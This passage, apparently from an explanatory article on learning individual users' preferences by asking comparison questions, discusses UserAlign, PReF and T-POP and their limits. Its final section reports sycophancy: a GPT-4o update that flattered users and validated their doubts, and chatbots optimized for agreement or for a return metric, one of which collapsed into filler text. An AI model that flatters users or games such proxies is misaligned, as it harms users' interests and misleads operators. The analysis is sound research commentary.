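The features save no questions if the goal is to find the very best of 20 answers. With 64 features, some weights will usually fit any ranking of the 20, so the system can't rule out an answer until it has lost a comparison. That takes 19 comparisons, the same as a plain knockout. The features help more when the search stops early. On prompts from various fields, ε = 0.5 led to a win rate of 84.8% after the user answered an average of five questions, compared with 75.3% after five random questions.

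Pădurean and colleagues also tried a pool of 1,000 dinner ideas. After ten random questions, the large pool led to worse answers, with a win rate of 76% compared with 89% for the pool of 20. Part of the reason is that ten random pairs include about 13 of the 20 answers in the small pool but at most 20 of the 1,000 in the large pool, so the user had judged almost none of the large pool. The test covered only 30 combinations of question and simulated user. UserAlign reached 91% with the large pool after ten questions, which suggests that asking about the leading candidates prevents much of the loss.

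### A test with 960 participants

Pădurean and colleagues then recruited 960 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each participant made either ten choices between dinner ideas or twenty between images, with the options picked by UserAlign or at random. Half played an assigned persona, and the rest followed their own tastes. Afterwards, without knowing which method had produced which answer, they compared the default with three other answers: the method's selection halfway through, its final selection and a random candidate. The table gives win rates for the final selections.

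| Task | Participant's role | Random candidate | Random questions | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner, 10 choices | Persona | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Dinner, 10 choices | Own tastes | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, 20 choices | Persona | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |
| Images, 20 choices | Own tastes | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |

Most of the gain came from asking any questions about the candidates, even random ones. For people choosing dinner by their own tastes, random questions raised the win rate by 33 points over a random candidate, and UserAlign's questions added another nine. Across all four rows, UserAlign's advantage over random questions averages 7.9 points with a standard error of 2.4, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence is weaker for people following their own tastes, where the advantage averages 6.2 points with a standard error of 3.6. Personas probably make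 choices more consistent, which suits a method that assumes consistency.

The participants judged the answers immediately after the questions, and UserAlign tends to show its current best answer repeatedly. Some participants may therefore have preferred an answer because they recognized it or had already picked it. Everyone answered a fixed number of questions, so the study didn't test the stopping rule on people.

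### When the user errs or changes her mind

The shortcut treats every click as correct, even a mistaken one. If the user mistakenly picks the leading answer over the best one, UserAlign discards all weights that rank the best answer higher, so the best answer can't challenge that answer again. If the best answer has to win ten comparisons and she makes a mistake in one out of twenty, it wins all ten only about 60% of the time.

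UserAlign also has little chance to detect the user's mistake. It asks only about challengers that could still win, so as long as the fitted weights agree with all her earlier choices, either reply is consistent with some remaining weights, and the method can't distinguish a mistake from a preference. If no weights fit all her choices, the method uses the best-fitting ones. No challenger can lead under those weights, so it stops and returns the current best output, even though the conflict among her choices is the strongest reason to doubt that output.

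Pădurean and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that people have clear and stable preferences in short sessions about a single task. This is plausible for choosing tonight's dinner, and picking the worse of two almost equally good answers does little harm. In a test with only two features, UserAlign also did better than random questions when simulated users made Bradley-Terry errors. But someone may start out wanting a quick meal and, after seeing several suggestions, decide that she would rather cook something special. The shortcut counts her first choice as much as her last. A system that keeps a posterior over the user weights, and so treats each choice as evidence, can recover from an error if later choices contradict it. It could also repeat an important comparison before it stops.

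### Learning about the user or finding one good answer

UserAlign's ten questions about dinner don't help with the next prompt. PReF asks its questions once and then uses the fitted weights for every later prompt, so it needs a different way to choose them. Shenfeld and colleagues select the pair that maximizes

dᵀH⁻¹d

where d is the difference between the two answers' base scores and H is the Hessian from the Laplace approximation. For differences of a fixed length, the maximum lies along the direction in which the weights are least certain. The system then tries to generate one answer on each side of average in that direction.

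For the user in the table of question values, this direction is formality, because only two of her ten comparisons concerned it. A question about formality alone is worth 0.28 for her current prompt, less than the 0.40 for a direct choice between the two finalists, but its answer is more likely to help with other prompts. On simulated users, answers to 15 questions chosen this way predicted preferences as well as answers to more than 40 random ones. However, neither this rule nor the posterior can show that a base function is missing.

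*Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits* (2014) shows that, for weighted-sum rewards, if the aim is to find the best option, questions about the differences that determine when to stop can be arbitrarily more efficient than questions that reduce uncertainty about every option. A user may be happy to answer ten questions about a wedding speech, but not about every email. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) therefore replaces repeated questioning with a brief onboarding that has to carry over to new requests.

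In T-POP, Qu and colleagues combine the two aims by having the model write two answers to each prompt at the same time, token by token. One follows the current estimate of the user's reward. The other does too, but adds a bonus for tokens whose effect on the reward, compared with the first answer, is uncertain. The user picks one, and the system retrains its reward network on all her choices so far. She is therefore judging answers that the search has already shaped. After enough choices, the system freezes the reward and writes only the first kind of answer.

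When the simulated user wanted concise answers, the pooled reward model used as judge gave the unsteered answers an average score of 0.39. T-POP reached 0.56 after five choices, 0.63 after ten and 0.66 at the end of training. After twenty choices it scored 0.64, compared with 0.51 when the second answer was a random sample, so the choice of second answer mattered a great deal. But Amulet, which is given the preference as a sentence, scored 0.67 without asking the user to choose anything, so asking a user what she wants takes less effort when she can say it.

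Qu and colleagues also reversed some of the simulated user's choices to test how well T-POP tolerates errors. With 37 of 100 choices reversed, the score fell only from 0.656 to 0.649. It was still 0.610 with 49 reversed, when the choices contain almost no information about the user, and 0.493 with 89 reversed, compared with 0.451 for an untrained reward network. Training the reward on mostly reversed choices should have made the answers less concise, so much of the measured gain probably comes from something other than learning the user's preferences. These results are therefore weak evidence that T-POP can cope with a careless user. The evidence that errors early or midway through training did more harm than late ones is also weak, since the difference was at most 0.013.

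A practical system could combine a short onboarding with occasional questions asking the user to compare the top candidate answers. It would ask a question only if the expected value exceeded a fixed threshold that accounts for the user's time, and it would add each reply to her record. These replies are especially useful for judging the strange answers that a strong search finds, but as with any comparison, the system learns little from them about qualities that both answers share.

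### Approval is also a proxy

Even a user who never misclicks may choose an answer that doesn't serve her interests. She makes her choice seconds after reading, when a flattering answer can look better than a useful one. Asking her for more choices would only add evidence that she likes flattery.

The clearest example involves reinforcement learning with feedback pooled from many users, rather than a reward fitted to one person. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, encouraged their anger and validated their doubts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery, but it did not isolate the effect of the ratings. It also saw cases where the model's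 memory of a user made flattery worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

Tests before the release didn't prevent the problem. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI finished the rollout on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later. The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so it had the same weakness as the new reward signal, which also measured whether people liked the answers at the time.

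OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Evidence from a mental-health chatbot suggests this may not be enough. In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model on pooled data to predict 39 signals of how users would behave, such as agreeing with the chatbot or returning later. They then continued 1,500 real conversations with simulated users, using these predictions to pick the best of four replies at each turn, and had another model predict whether each user would return. The table shows changes compared with picking replies at random.

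| Replies selected for | Predicted return | User agrees | User gains an insight | Words per user message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement alone | +1.5 points | +8.6 points | −0.8 points | −2.4 |
| A mix of 26 signals | +1.5 points | +1.3 points | +0.2 points | −0.3 |

The two selection rules had almost the same effect on predicted return, but users wrote less when agreement was the only goal. They also showed fewer signs of distress, which Zhu, Cahn and colleagues interpret as users disclosing less rather than feeling better. An operator who looked only at return visits would hardly notice the difference. Predicted return was even more misleading for one training method, which raised it by 7 points, nearly twice as much as best-of-64, although the chatbot's replies had become a repeated filler word.

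In a live trial with about 6,700 users in each group, a chatbot trained on the mix of signals raised the share of users who returned after a week by 2.6 percentage points. The company, Slingshot AI, considered the version that optimized agreement alone unsafe and didn't release it, so the evidence of harm comes only from simulated users. Slingshot AI also chose the weights in the mix by its own judgment.

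A system that learns from one user's choices faces the same problem. If she prefers the answer that agrees with her in each of ten pairs, UserAlign will look for the answer in the pool that agrees with her most, and PReF will learn to favor agreement on every prompt. The system needs another kind of evidence, such as her report a week later on whether the advice helped. An operator could also penalize flattery for all users, but that would put the operator's view of what is good for her above her choices.
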